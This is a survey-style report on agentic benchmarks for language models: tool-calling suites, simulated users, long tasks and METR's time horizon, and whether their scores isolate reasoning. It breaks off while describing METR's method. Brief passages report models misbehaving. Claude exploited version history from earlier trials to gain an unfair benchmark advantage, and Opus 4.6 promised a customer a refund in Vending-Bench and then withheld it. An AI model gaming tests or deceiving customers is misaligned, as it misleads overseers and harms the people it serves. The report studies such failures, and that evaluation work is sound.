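# Agentic benchmarks for language models: tool calling, long tasks, changing environments, and whether the scores isolate reasoning

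## What an agentic benchmark measures and what goes into its score

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks in which a language model uses tools to act repeatedly on an environment and is graded on the result. In older benchmarks, the model mostly answers set questions, such as multiple-choice chemistry questions or competition mathematics problems. An agentic task might be to fix a bug in a large codebase, issue a refund in a shop's customer database, or find a fact that takes an hour of web searching. Researchers have built many such benchmarks, and *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,304 papers on them.

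People use agentic benchmark scores to choose between models and to track progress. Much besides reasoning affects these scores, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model reasons better, though people often read it that way.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To search a flight database or edit a file it depends on other software, which researchers call the harness (many papers call it the scaffold). Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that this software runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents differ in the details but share the core:

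1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of the available tools with the arguments each one takes, some facts about the environment, and the task.
2. The model processes the prompt and produces either a final message or a tool call, meaning a structured request to run a command, query a database and so on.
3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the prompt.
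4. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, and the cycle repeats.
5. When the model produces a message without a tool call, the loop ends. On a benchmark, grading follows.

A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each one. Every model has a context window, which limits how much text it can process at once, so the harness also has to keep the history within that limit. Codex does this by compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter substitute once it passes a certain length. The model's input late in a long task therefore depends partly on what the harness kept.

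A trajectory is the complete record of an attempt, with its messages, tool calls and tool results in order. The scorer, which may be a program, a rubric or another model acting as judge, can grade the attempt using the trajectory, the final state of the environment, or both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say in its last message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

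### Five inputs to one number

For a given set of tasks, the score is a function of at least five things:

S(model, harness, tools, environment, scorer)

The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a database, a file system or a website, together with its current state. A model and a harness together form a system, and an agentic benchmark always tests a system. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a 2025 survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, compares testing a language model to testing an engine, and testing an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions.

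Leaderboards nevertheless tend to list scores under the names of models. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty of comparing these scores as an identification problem, because a gap between two models' scores may come from the models themselves, but also from a harness that suits one of them better, an environment that changed between the two tests, or the scorer's conventions.

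How much one has to assume depends on the claim. If model A beats model B with the same harness, tools, environment and scorer, the result supports the claim that A does better in that set-up. Claiming that A is the better agent model in general also requires assuming that A would still beat B with a different harness. Claiming from a single low score that a model cannot do the tasks requires assuming that nothing else caused the failures. Claiming that A reasons better than B requires assuming that the gap comes from reasoning and not from, for instance, A's greater familiarity with the tool-call format. A confound is a factor of this kind, which affects the score but is not the skill named in the claim.

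Chance also affects the score, because the same system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore run several trials, and the score depends on how they combine the results. Anthropic notes that a system with a 75% success rate per trial passes three trials in a row only about 42% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to hold the harness and the environment fixed, but only when comparing models. Someone choosing a finished product wants to know which system gets the work done, so a score that mixes all five inputs is the right one for that choice.

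### Reasoning, planning, execution and knowledge

Even when a score gap comes from the model, any of several skills could explain it. Papers use the relevant terms in very different ways, so this report defines four of them.

Reasoning is drawing correct conclusions from the available information, including conclusions about what to do next. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order. It overlaps with reasoning because a good plan usually rests on inferences, but some tests target it separately. Mohammadi and colleagues define planning as picking the right set of tools in an appropriate order. Execution is carrying out the chosen steps, which includes filling in the right arguments and copying numbers correctly. Knowledge is what the model learned in training rather than from the task, such as the fact that LIS is the code for Lisbon's airport.

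Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, put the line between thinking and acting into a formula. At each step the agent has a history of what it has observed, thought and done so far. It produces a thought and then an external action, and the probability of the pair splits in two:

P(thought, action | history) = P(thought | history) × P(action | history, thought)

The first factor covers reasoning and planning, and the second covers execution. An agent can fail by faithfully carrying out a bad thought or by botching the action after a good one. The formula states this distinction clearly but doesn't help measure it from the score alone. A scorer that checks only the final state of the environment has no access to the thoughts, so it gives both failures a zero.

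### Booking the cheapest flight

Suppose an agent has to book the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Berlin on 12 March that meets the company's travel policy. The policy allows only economy class and at most one stop, and it requires a checked bag, whose price counts towards the total. The agent has tools for reading the policy, searching for flights and making a booking. The search tool returns twenty flights to a page, in order of departure. The first page includes a flight for €150, plus €45 for a bag. The right answer is an evening flight on the second page, which costs €180 with the bag included.

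The agent can fail in at least these ways:

- It sees both flights, compares €150 with €180, forgets the bag and books the wrong one.
- It writes the date as "12 March" where the tool requires digits, and the harness throws the call away.
- It never opens the second page of results.
- It picks the right flight but, at step 40 of a long booking process, mistypes the traveller's passport number.
- Between the search and the booking, the €180 fare goes up to €210. The other flight, at €195 with its bag, is now the cheapest, and the agent books the evening flight anyway.
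- The harness cuts long tool results short, and the evening flight was in the part that it dropped.
- The agent books the right flight and reports a price of "€180", and the scorer accepts only "180.00 EUR".

Only the forgotten bag is a reasoning failure regardless of the details. The badly formatted date and the passport number are execution failures, though the date error is partly due to the harness. Zhu and colleagues point out that a strict parser rejects a slightly malformed call that a more lenient one would repair, so the same model output can fail in one harness and succeed in another. The truncated result is a harness error if the cut left no sign that the agent could notice. The rejected price is a scorer error. A real example of a scorer error comes from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In a flight-booking task, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's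 policy that got the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen, and the scorer marked the attempt as failed.

The unread page and the changed fare are harder to classify. If the first page included a line like "page 1 of 2", the agent could have inferred that a cheaper flight might exist, and booking without checking was bad reasoning or bad planning, which are hard to tell apart here. If the tool gave no sign of a second page, the fault lies with the tool. If the booking tool displayed the new fare and asked for confirmation, the agent should have compared fares again. If it charged the card without showing the new fare, better reasoning would not have helped. Someone has to read the trajectory to distinguish these cases, because they all receive the same grade.

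Published failures are just as mixed. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent benchmarks and groups the reported failures under six headings: tool calls, planning and constraints, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faults in the measurement. Reasoning has no heading of its own. The forgotten bag would probably go under planning and constraints, with failures that have quite different causes.

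The agent could also pass without reasoning. If the search tool sorts by price and the cheapest flight happens to comply with the policy, an agent that books the top row without opening the policy gets full marks. If the environment still holds the reservation from an earlier, successful attempt, an agent that finds it can copy it. Anthropic saw something similar in its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by looking through the version history from previous trials.

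### Two directions of error

A score can therefore mislead in two directions, because a system can fail for reasons other than poor reasoning and can succeed without reasoning. Even when these errors affect every system equally, they shrink the differences between scores. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's tasks are broken so that every system fails them, and another tenth so that every system passes. A system that solves 90% of the sound tasks then scores 82%, and one that solves 20% scores 26%. The ranking is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 70 points to 56. Errors that affect some systems more than others are worse, because they can reverse the ranking. For example, if one model was trained on the harness's format for tool calls and another was not, the strict parser lowers only the second model's score.

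Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, because they had to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what people use it to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. One of its recommendations is to measure the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. About a fifth of the benchmarks, for example, required answers in a structured format that can itself be hard for a model to produce. The paper suggests testing such side skills separately and allowing retries, so that a formatting mistake isn't counted as a failure at the task. In the flight example, that would mean checking beforehand whether the model can write a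 date in the format the tool requires.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states a condition called protocol validity, under which a score supports a claim about a capability only if the test keeps that capability necessary for success. This condition rules out the lucky top row and the copied reservation. It doesn't prevent a scorer from rejecting an agent's correct answer, because a skill can be necessary for success without being sufficient. A designer who wants to isolate reasoning, so that differences in score can come only from reasoning, has to address both success without the required reasoning and failure despite it.

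Most agentic benchmarks do not attempt this. *PACE* (2026), by Song, Sutawika and colleagues, includes a table showing which of eleven abilities various benchmarks require, with reasoning, planning, tool calling, error recovery and the handling of long contexts as separate entries. The four agentic benchmarks in the table require between eight and ten of these abilities, while AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, requires only reasoning and following instructions.

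Removing the tools does not guarantee that a score isolates reasoning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 single-turn benchmarks. For reasoning and knowledge, benchmarks said to test the same concept mostly did not rank the models more alike than benchmarks said to test different concepts. Giving each model a separate ability score for each benchmark in a pair hardly predicted its answers better than a single score did, and the improvement was no larger for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. In a comparison covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared concept. Some of these results may only reflect the tendency of strong models to be strong at everything, which Desai and colleagues did not correct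 for.

The same tendency probably explains why results on non-agentic benchmarks can predict agentic scores. Song and colleagues picked about 100 questions from non-agentic benchmarks and used a model's results on them to predict its score on each of the four agentic benchmarks. Across 14 models, the average error was under 4%. The scores are therefore far from arbitrary, and the method looks very useful for forecasting them cheaply. But an accurate forecast doesn't show which ability produced the score, so the worry about confounds remains. The procedure picks questions largely because results on them rise and fall with the agentic score, and among models that improve at everything together, a question about following instructions can track that score as well as a question about logic.

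## Tool calling: what the suites test and what else they pick up

Every agentic benchmark requires tool calls, so a model that handles them badly scores low on every benchmark, however well it reasons. An agent has to get at least six things right for a tool call to help it, and these draw on different abilities.

### The stages of a call

The table follows one call in the example of the flight from Lisbon to Berlin on 12 March.

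| Stage | Example of a failure | What it mainly takes |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call a tool | Quoting a fare from memory, or searching the web for the capital of Germany | Inference about what the model can do unaided |
| Choosing the tool | Opening the train search | Inference if several tools overlap, otherwise little more than reading |
| Filling the arguments | Searching for 12 May | Sometimes inference, sometimes only careful copying |
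| Writing valid syntax | Writing "12 March" where the tool requires digits | Familiarity with the interface |
| Reading the result | Taking a fare without a bag for the full price | Familiarity with the output format, and some inference |
| Using the result | Reading both fares correctly and booking the dearer flight | Inference |

Familiarity with the interface affects scores even when the inferences stay the same. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service benchmark, tested models on the same tasks with both the function-calling format their developers had built in and a plain-text format described in the prompt. The strongest models consistently did better with the built-in format.

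Inference and familiarity mix most when a model fills in a tool's arguments. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to exchange a lamp for a less bright one and prefers an AC adapter to batteries or USB. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, called the right tool but failed to work out which lamp in the inventory fitted the request. Weaker models made the cruder mistake of inventing identifiers. GPT-3.5 made about two calls per retail task with a nonexistent user, product, order or item ID, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o. Both mistakes put a wrong value in an argument, but only choosing the lamp required much reasoning.

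Deciding whether to call a tool at all seems to depend on yet another factor. In *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that giving agents the history of their earlier steps improved their choice of tools and arguments but had little effect on whether they made a call.

### Grading the call itself

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* started from the calls themselves. In its simplest track, a model receives a request and one or more function descriptions, and it writes a call such as:

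search_flights(origin="LIS", destination="BER", date="2027-03-12")

The scorer parses this text into an abstract syntax tree, a data structure that separates the function's name from the names and values of its arguments. It then compares the tree with a specification of the acceptable answers. Named arguments can appear in any order, but the function and the values must match the specification. The method scales easily to thousands of functions because the scorer doesn't have to run them.

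This kind of grading covers only the stages up to valid syntax, because no result comes back for the model to read. It also marks an unusual call wrong even if it would have worked, unless the specification allows for it. The score still depends partly on knowledge. A model that writes "TXL", the code of a Berlin airport that closed in 2020, fails even if its reasoning and syntax are perfect.

BFCL also tests whether models refrain from making a call when no function fits the request. The current version has 1,124 such items out of 5,106, according to the *bfcl_v4* page of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. A model that always makes a call fails all of them. Later tracks added multi-turn conversations and tools whose state persists between calls, and the current version adds web search, memory and a test of sensitivity to format changes.

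The best BFCL V4 score that the tracking site LLM Reference listed in October 2026 was 77.5%. That entry dates from April and doesn't record the harness, so it may understate what newer models can do. The fourth-placed entry, GLM-4.6, scored 72.4% overall and 68% on the multi-turn part. Models therefore still have some room to improve on the suite as a whole, but much less on single-turn calls, its easiest part. The BFCL paper already reported that the best models excelled at these calls, and it named memory, dynamic decision-making and long-horizon reasoning as the open problems.

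### Grading what the calls did

τ-bench ignores the form of the calls and grades their consequences. The agent works for an online shop or an airline. It has tools for reading and changing the company's database, a policy document that it must follow, and a customer to talk to. Another language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see.

In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of the two is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The task has one correct outcome, which is a return of the bottle and no other change to the database. The agent must also have mentioned the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score for the attempt is

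r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the target and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Otherwise they are 0, so half a solution earns nothing.

The agent can take any route to the target, which is an advantage over comparing calls with a specification. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect score doesn't guarantee good conduct. For instance, the agent may return the bottle without first getting the customer's confirmation, as the policy requires. An agent that does nothing can also pass tasks whose correct outcome is an unchanged database.

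Yao and colleagues examined 36 retail tasks that GPT-4o failed through its own fault. In 55%, it filled in a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25%, it made the wrong decision, for example by exchanging one item immediately when the customer had two to exchange and the policy allowed only one exchange call per order. In 19%, it handled only part of a request. Yao and colleagues see the largest group as evidence of weak reasoning over databases, but that group also includes cases where the agent just left out a tracking number, so not all of the 55% are reasoning failures.

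Another experiment removed the policy document to test whether the agents needed it. GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so most of its successes there probably came from common sense about how shops work. On the airline tasks, which have odder rules about baggage and cabin classes, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-3.5's rate on the airline tasks barely changed (10.8% to 9.6%), apparently because it could not use the rules in the first place. The retail and airline tasks therefore depend to quite different degrees on following written rules, even though they share a scorer and the same kind of user.

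### Success in all of k tries

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure how consistently an agent succeeds. It is the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k independent tries at the same task, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions and keep the one that works. A company that handles a million refund requests also needs consistency, because each customer sees only one attempt.

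If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, and the tries are independent, then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

so it gets through eight tries without a failure only 43% of the time. In practice, evaluators run each task n times, count the successes c, and estimate pass^k for that task as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. With three successes in four runs and k = 2, there are six possible pairs of runs, of which three contain two successes, so the estimate is 50%.

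Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^k scores. If an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 is about 43%. Any other distribution of success rates with the same average gives a higher pass^8. For example, an agent that always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the other 10% has a pass^8 of 90%. GPT-4o averaged about 61% on the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of just under 25%. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved a fair number of tasks almost every time.

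A more accurate agent can also be less consistent. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard uses the 26 airline tasks left after removing those with known faults, and it rates the consistency of each agent's outcomes from 0 to 1. One agent with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50 for consistency, while another with 59.2% accuracy scores 0.65.

A steep drop in pass^k can come from variation in the simulated customer as well as from erratic reasoning by the agent. In the original τ-bench runs, Yao and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, to 0 for the agent and 1 for the simulated customer, so much of the variation between tries probably started with the customer. The drop still shows a real weakness, because the agent could not cope with differently worded versions of the same request, but a more predictable customer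 might have produced a much gentler drop.

### When the user can act too

In τ-bench, only the agent can change the environment. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain that works more like real technical support, where the customer holds the phone and the agent has to talk them through the repair. The simulated customer has 30 tools for actions such as checking the status bar or switching off airplane mode. The agent has 13 for actions on the company's side, such as enabling roaming.

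A generator builds the tasks by combining small faults. Each fault has three parts: a function that creates it (switch airplane mode on), one or more calls that fix it (switch airplane mode off), and an assertion about the final state (the phone has service). The generator produces 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. It checks that the listed fixes solve each task and that the task stays unsolved until all of them have run. The scorer tests only the assertions, so the final database doesn't have to match a single target. Barres and colleagues also ran the tasks without the user, or with the plan supplied, to separate reasoning from communication.

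When the benchmark came out in June 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 49%. The domain is now saturated. In late November 2026, the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, showed top scores of 99.1%, 99.1% and 98.8%. A score of 99.1% is about one failure in 114 tasks. Two of those three models are labeled "Flash", a name developers usually give to their smaller and faster versions, so the top of this table no longer shows which model is the most capable.

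Other domains in the same family are far from saturated. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page quotes results that Aleph Alpha published for its model Kolibri-1: 94.7% on telecom, 76.7% on airline, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on a newer banking domain. A model's τ-bench score depends mostly on the domain, so a score quoted without the domain is hard to interpret.

### Finding the right tool or rule

Sierra, the company behind the series, released the banking domain in March 2026 as part of τ³-bench. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement, the rules are spread over 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens, and some of the tools appear only in those documents. An agent handling a disputed card payment may have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

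GPT-5.2, the best model at launch, solved about 25% of the banking tasks. When Sierra gave models the exact documents they needed, the success rate rose to only 40%, so finding the documents was part of the difficulty but not most of it. Sierra attributes the remaining failures to trouble understanding the documents, drawing conclusions and carrying out the actions, but the experiment doesn't show how much each of these skills contributed. By 1 December 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page had reached 51.3%, with two other models within a point of it.

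τ³-bench also has a voice version, in which it is easier to see how a score can fall for reasons unrelated to reasoning. With clean audio, voice agents from three providers succeeded on 31% to 51% of tasks. With accents, background noise and a poor connection, they succeeded on 26% to 38%. A typical failure begins when the agent mishears one letter of a name or an email address, so that it can't verify the caller, and everything after that goes wrong.

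Two other suites test tool use in ways that the τ suites originally did not. ToolSandbox (Lu, Holleis et al., 2024) uses tools that depend on one another through a shared state. For example, sending a message may fail until the agent has switched on the phone's mobile service. Its scorer checks milestones along the way, which shows where an attempt went wrong more precisely than a single pass or fail at the end.

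Newer suites often use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. A provider describes its tools once, in a standard form, and any compatible harness can offer them to a model. This makes it practical for benchmark designers to give an agent many services at once. *Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,588 tasks in 42 domains, built on MCP services with tools that change between versions. The best system, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, solved 42.3% of the tasks.

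Qiao and colleagues also measured how well systems chose tools from the large catalogue. The best system loaded 90% of the tools in the reference solution, but only 20% of the tools it loaded belonged to that solution. Loading the other tools was not necessarily a mistake, since the reference is just the most efficient route that Qiao and colleagues could construct, and some of the extra tools may have been useful or harmless.

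Δτ-Bench scores attempts more leniently than τ-bench. An attempt passes if the agent makes all the required database changes, even if it also makes others. An agent that refunds the right order but accidentally cancels another would pass in Δτ-Bench and fail in τ-bench. The 42.3% is therefore a low score on a fairly lenient test, and it isn't directly comparable with scores from the older suites.

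### Tool skill and reasoning come apart

Most suites give the model a task that needs a tool and check whether it uses the tool properly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built the When2Tool benchmark to test whether models can tell when they need one. Its 18 environments are of three kinds, which depend on whether the model can do a calculation unaided, whether it knows a fact, or whether it can reliably trace a procedure with many steps. Each environment has easy tasks that most models can solve without a tool, hard tasks that they almost never can, and tasks in between. The hard factual questions, for instance, are about invented people and events, so the model cannot have learned the answers in training.

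The models called tools far too often. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. When told that tools were expensive, the models made fewer calls but also dropped calls they needed. For the small model Qwen3-4B, cutting one call per task lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones.

Prompting the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting lowered Llama-3.3-70B's overall accuracy from 83.1% to 47.9%, because the model wrote that it would call a tool and then never produced a valid call. An attempt could therefore fail even when the stated plan was sensible.

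Sun and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to predict whether a model would fail a task without a tool, using the model's internal activations before it had written anything. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random task that needs a tool above a random one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers used the classifier's prediction to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question", the number of calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

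They conclude that models already know when they need a tool but fail to act on that knowledge. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the activations might encode obvious features of the task, such as very long numbers, that correlate with difficulty. That is less likely given that the classifier also worked well within each difficulty level, but it could still have learned that some environments are harder than others. Either way, the model had the information it needed for the decision and still made unnecessary calls. The number of such calls is therefore weak evidence of what the model could have worked out.

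*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to tools that don't exist. Each request required a particular tool, such as a question about the current time in a village, but the model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that it couldn't help.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, by reinforcement learning to think and then act on tool-use tasks. The results went in opposite directions:

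- On part of BFCL's multi-turn track, the model's score rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.
- With no tools available, the share of responses with an invented tool rose from 34.8% to 90.2%.
- With only an irrelevant tool available, the share of responses that misused it or invented another rose from 54.7% to 100%.

The BFCL result alone would have suggested that the model had become better at using tools. BFCL includes items with no suitable function in order to catch this problem, but the multi-turn score that Yin and colleagues reported comes from a different part of the suite.

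To test whether the reasoning or just the training was responsible, Yin and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same data without the thinking step. Its rate of invented tools rose only to 41.4%, which they take as evidence that the thinking step is what matters. But the copy trained with the thinking step also learned the training tasks much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so it may have invented more tools because the training had changed it more. In a further experiment, training on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also raised the rate, which partly answers this objection.

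The size of the effect varies widely. In Qwen3-32B, a larger model with an optional thinking mode, turning that mode on raised the rate with no tools available only from 5.1% to 8.8%. The experiments covered fairly small open models, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

Inventing a clock tool is arguably a reasoning failure, because the prompt shows which tools exist. The experiments show that training which improves reasoning on mathematics or multi-step tasks can make models worse at this inference, but not that tool use needs no reasoning.

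### The simulated user as a source of variation

In the τ suites and Δτ-Bench, a language model plays the customer, and it makes mistakes too. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each conversation in a set where GPT-4.1 played the customer. They found customer errors in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the telecom ones. Most errors were harmless, but the customer made the task impossible in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations, for example by asking for something that contradicted its own goal. With that customer, even a perfect agent would have scored only about 87% on the airline tasks. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the simulated phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

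The simulated customer's errors can also help the agent pass, for instance when the customer volunteers a detail that the agent was supposed to ask for. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated users, found that the simulated user had broken the rules of its role in nearly a quarter of successful attempts.

The choice of model to play the customer also affects the agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On most leaderboards, a gap of about nine points between two agents would look like a clear difference in ability.

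Seshadri and colleagues also recruited people to play the customer in 18 retail tasks spanning six levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five runs (60%), it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Chance probably explains part of the improvement on the hardest tasks, because five runs is a small sample and tasks chosen for extreme results tend to give less extreme ones when repeated. That effect can't easily explain the drop on the tasks with a 60% success rate. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), a difference that tests with a single simulated customer would not show.

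A larger comparison points to one reason for such gaps. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative than people. They tended to give all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they adjusted without complaint where people would object. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" that raises success rates above what agents achieve with people. More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, so the problem won't necessarily disappear as models improve.

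In the same study, Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and measured how far the agent's success rate with each simulated user differed from its rate with people. When GPT-4o played the customer, the average difference was about 0.10, compared with about 0.08 between one group of people and another. So a simulated customer can behave quite unlike a person and still lead to a similar overall success rate, at least for the one agent in this study.

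How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge, and that agents have to cope with them. That is a good reason to include difficult customers when a company is choosing a support agent. But if the test is meant to compare how well two models reason, the simulated customer is a confound. Using the same customer model for both doesn't fully remove the problem, because its habits may suit one agent better than the other. Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several customer models to show how much the score depends on that choice.

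## How long tasks are built and measured

The tool-calling suites consist mostly of conversations and lookups. Other benchmarks give an agent work that would take a person hours or days, such as repairing a large codebase. Developers call all of these long tasks, but a task can be long in at least four ways:

- Human working time is how long a competent person needs.
- The number of tool calls is how often the agent acts on the environment.
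- The amount of context is how much text the model has to process on the way. Developers count it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.
- The number of dependent decisions is the length of the longest chain in which each choice needs the outcome of the one before.

Measures of task length, such as the number of tool calls, the amount of text processed and the number of decisions, often give different results. Filling in a long booking form takes many tool calls but few decisions. Finding one sentence in a 10-million-word archive requires processing a lot of text, but the archive can be split into pieces and searched in parallel. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, doesn't count such searches as long tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes solving 1,000 one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. METR's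 typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

A task can also be long for a person and short for an agent. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write in one attempt what a programmer would build up by trial and error, and they need to look up less. A task that takes a person an afternoon may therefore take an agent only a few calls, partly because the model learned the relevant documentation in training.

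The number of dependent decisions is probably the most relevant of the four for claims about reasoning, since the others can grow without any inference getting harder. It is also the hardest to count, because two agents can reach the same result through very different steps.

### Repairing code and working in a terminal

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench (2023) from 2,294 problems that developers had reported and fixed in 12 popular Python projects. The agent gets the report and the codebase as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code to solve the problem. To check the solution, the scorer runs tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. It also runs tests that passed both before and after the fix, to check that the agent didn't break anything. An attempt succeeds only if all of these tests pass.

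Most later results come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that programmers screened and OpenAI published in 2024. The codebases are large, but the programmers estimated that about nine in ten of the problems would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. In 2023 the best model solved about 2% of the original set, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% on Verified for Claude Mythos Preview. Faulty tests and leaked solutions make the last few percentage points hard to interpret.

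SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, requires bigger code changes. Its 1,865 problems come from 41 codebases, and the reference solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. Scale AI keeps some problems private and took others from companies' proprietary code, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. GPT-5 had the highest score at launch, 23.3%. Anthropic reported 77.8% for Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it used a different harness, which may explain part of the increase.

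Terminal-Bench covers more than code repair. The agent works by typing commands in a container, an isolated computing environment. The 89 tasks in version 2.0 include setting up a web server for a code repository, training a text classifier and recovering the password of an encrypted archive. Tests check the state of the container at the end, so the agent can use any method. Mythos Preview scored 82.0% in April 2026. Elapsed time is a poor measure of the reasoning in these tasks, because a training run can last an hour while the agent makes no decisions.

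### Running a business for a year

In Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, Andon Labs, 2025), the agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, email them orders, restock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each step is simple, so the benchmark tests whether the agent can keep making sensible decisions over a run that can exceed 20 million tokens.

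Vending-Bench 2 runs a one-year simulation and scores the model by its bank balance at the end. Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so models still had a lot of room to improve. A balance is a finer measure than a pass or fail, but it also rewards anything that makes money. For example, Opus 4.6 saved money by promising a customer a refund and then not paying it.

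Vending-Bench simulates months, but the one person who played the original version for comparison had five hours. Measured by human working time, it is shorter than some debugging tasks that take an agent far fewer calls and tokens.

### METR's time horizon

Scores from these suites don't share a unit, so points on SWE-bench Pro can't be converted into dollars in Vending-Bench. METR addresses this by expressing difficulty in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

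The current suite, version 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. HCAST supplies 157 of them, ranging from short jobs to work that takes many hours. RE-Bench supplies five machine-learning research problems in which the agent must optimize something, such as a program's speed. The other 66, from a set called SWAA, are very short software tasks that METR needs to measure early models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives two examples of the longer tasks: speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, which takes a person about eight hours, and repairing the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot, which takes about 30.

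METR calculates a horizon in three steps.

1. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. When METR has no successful human time, it estimates the length.
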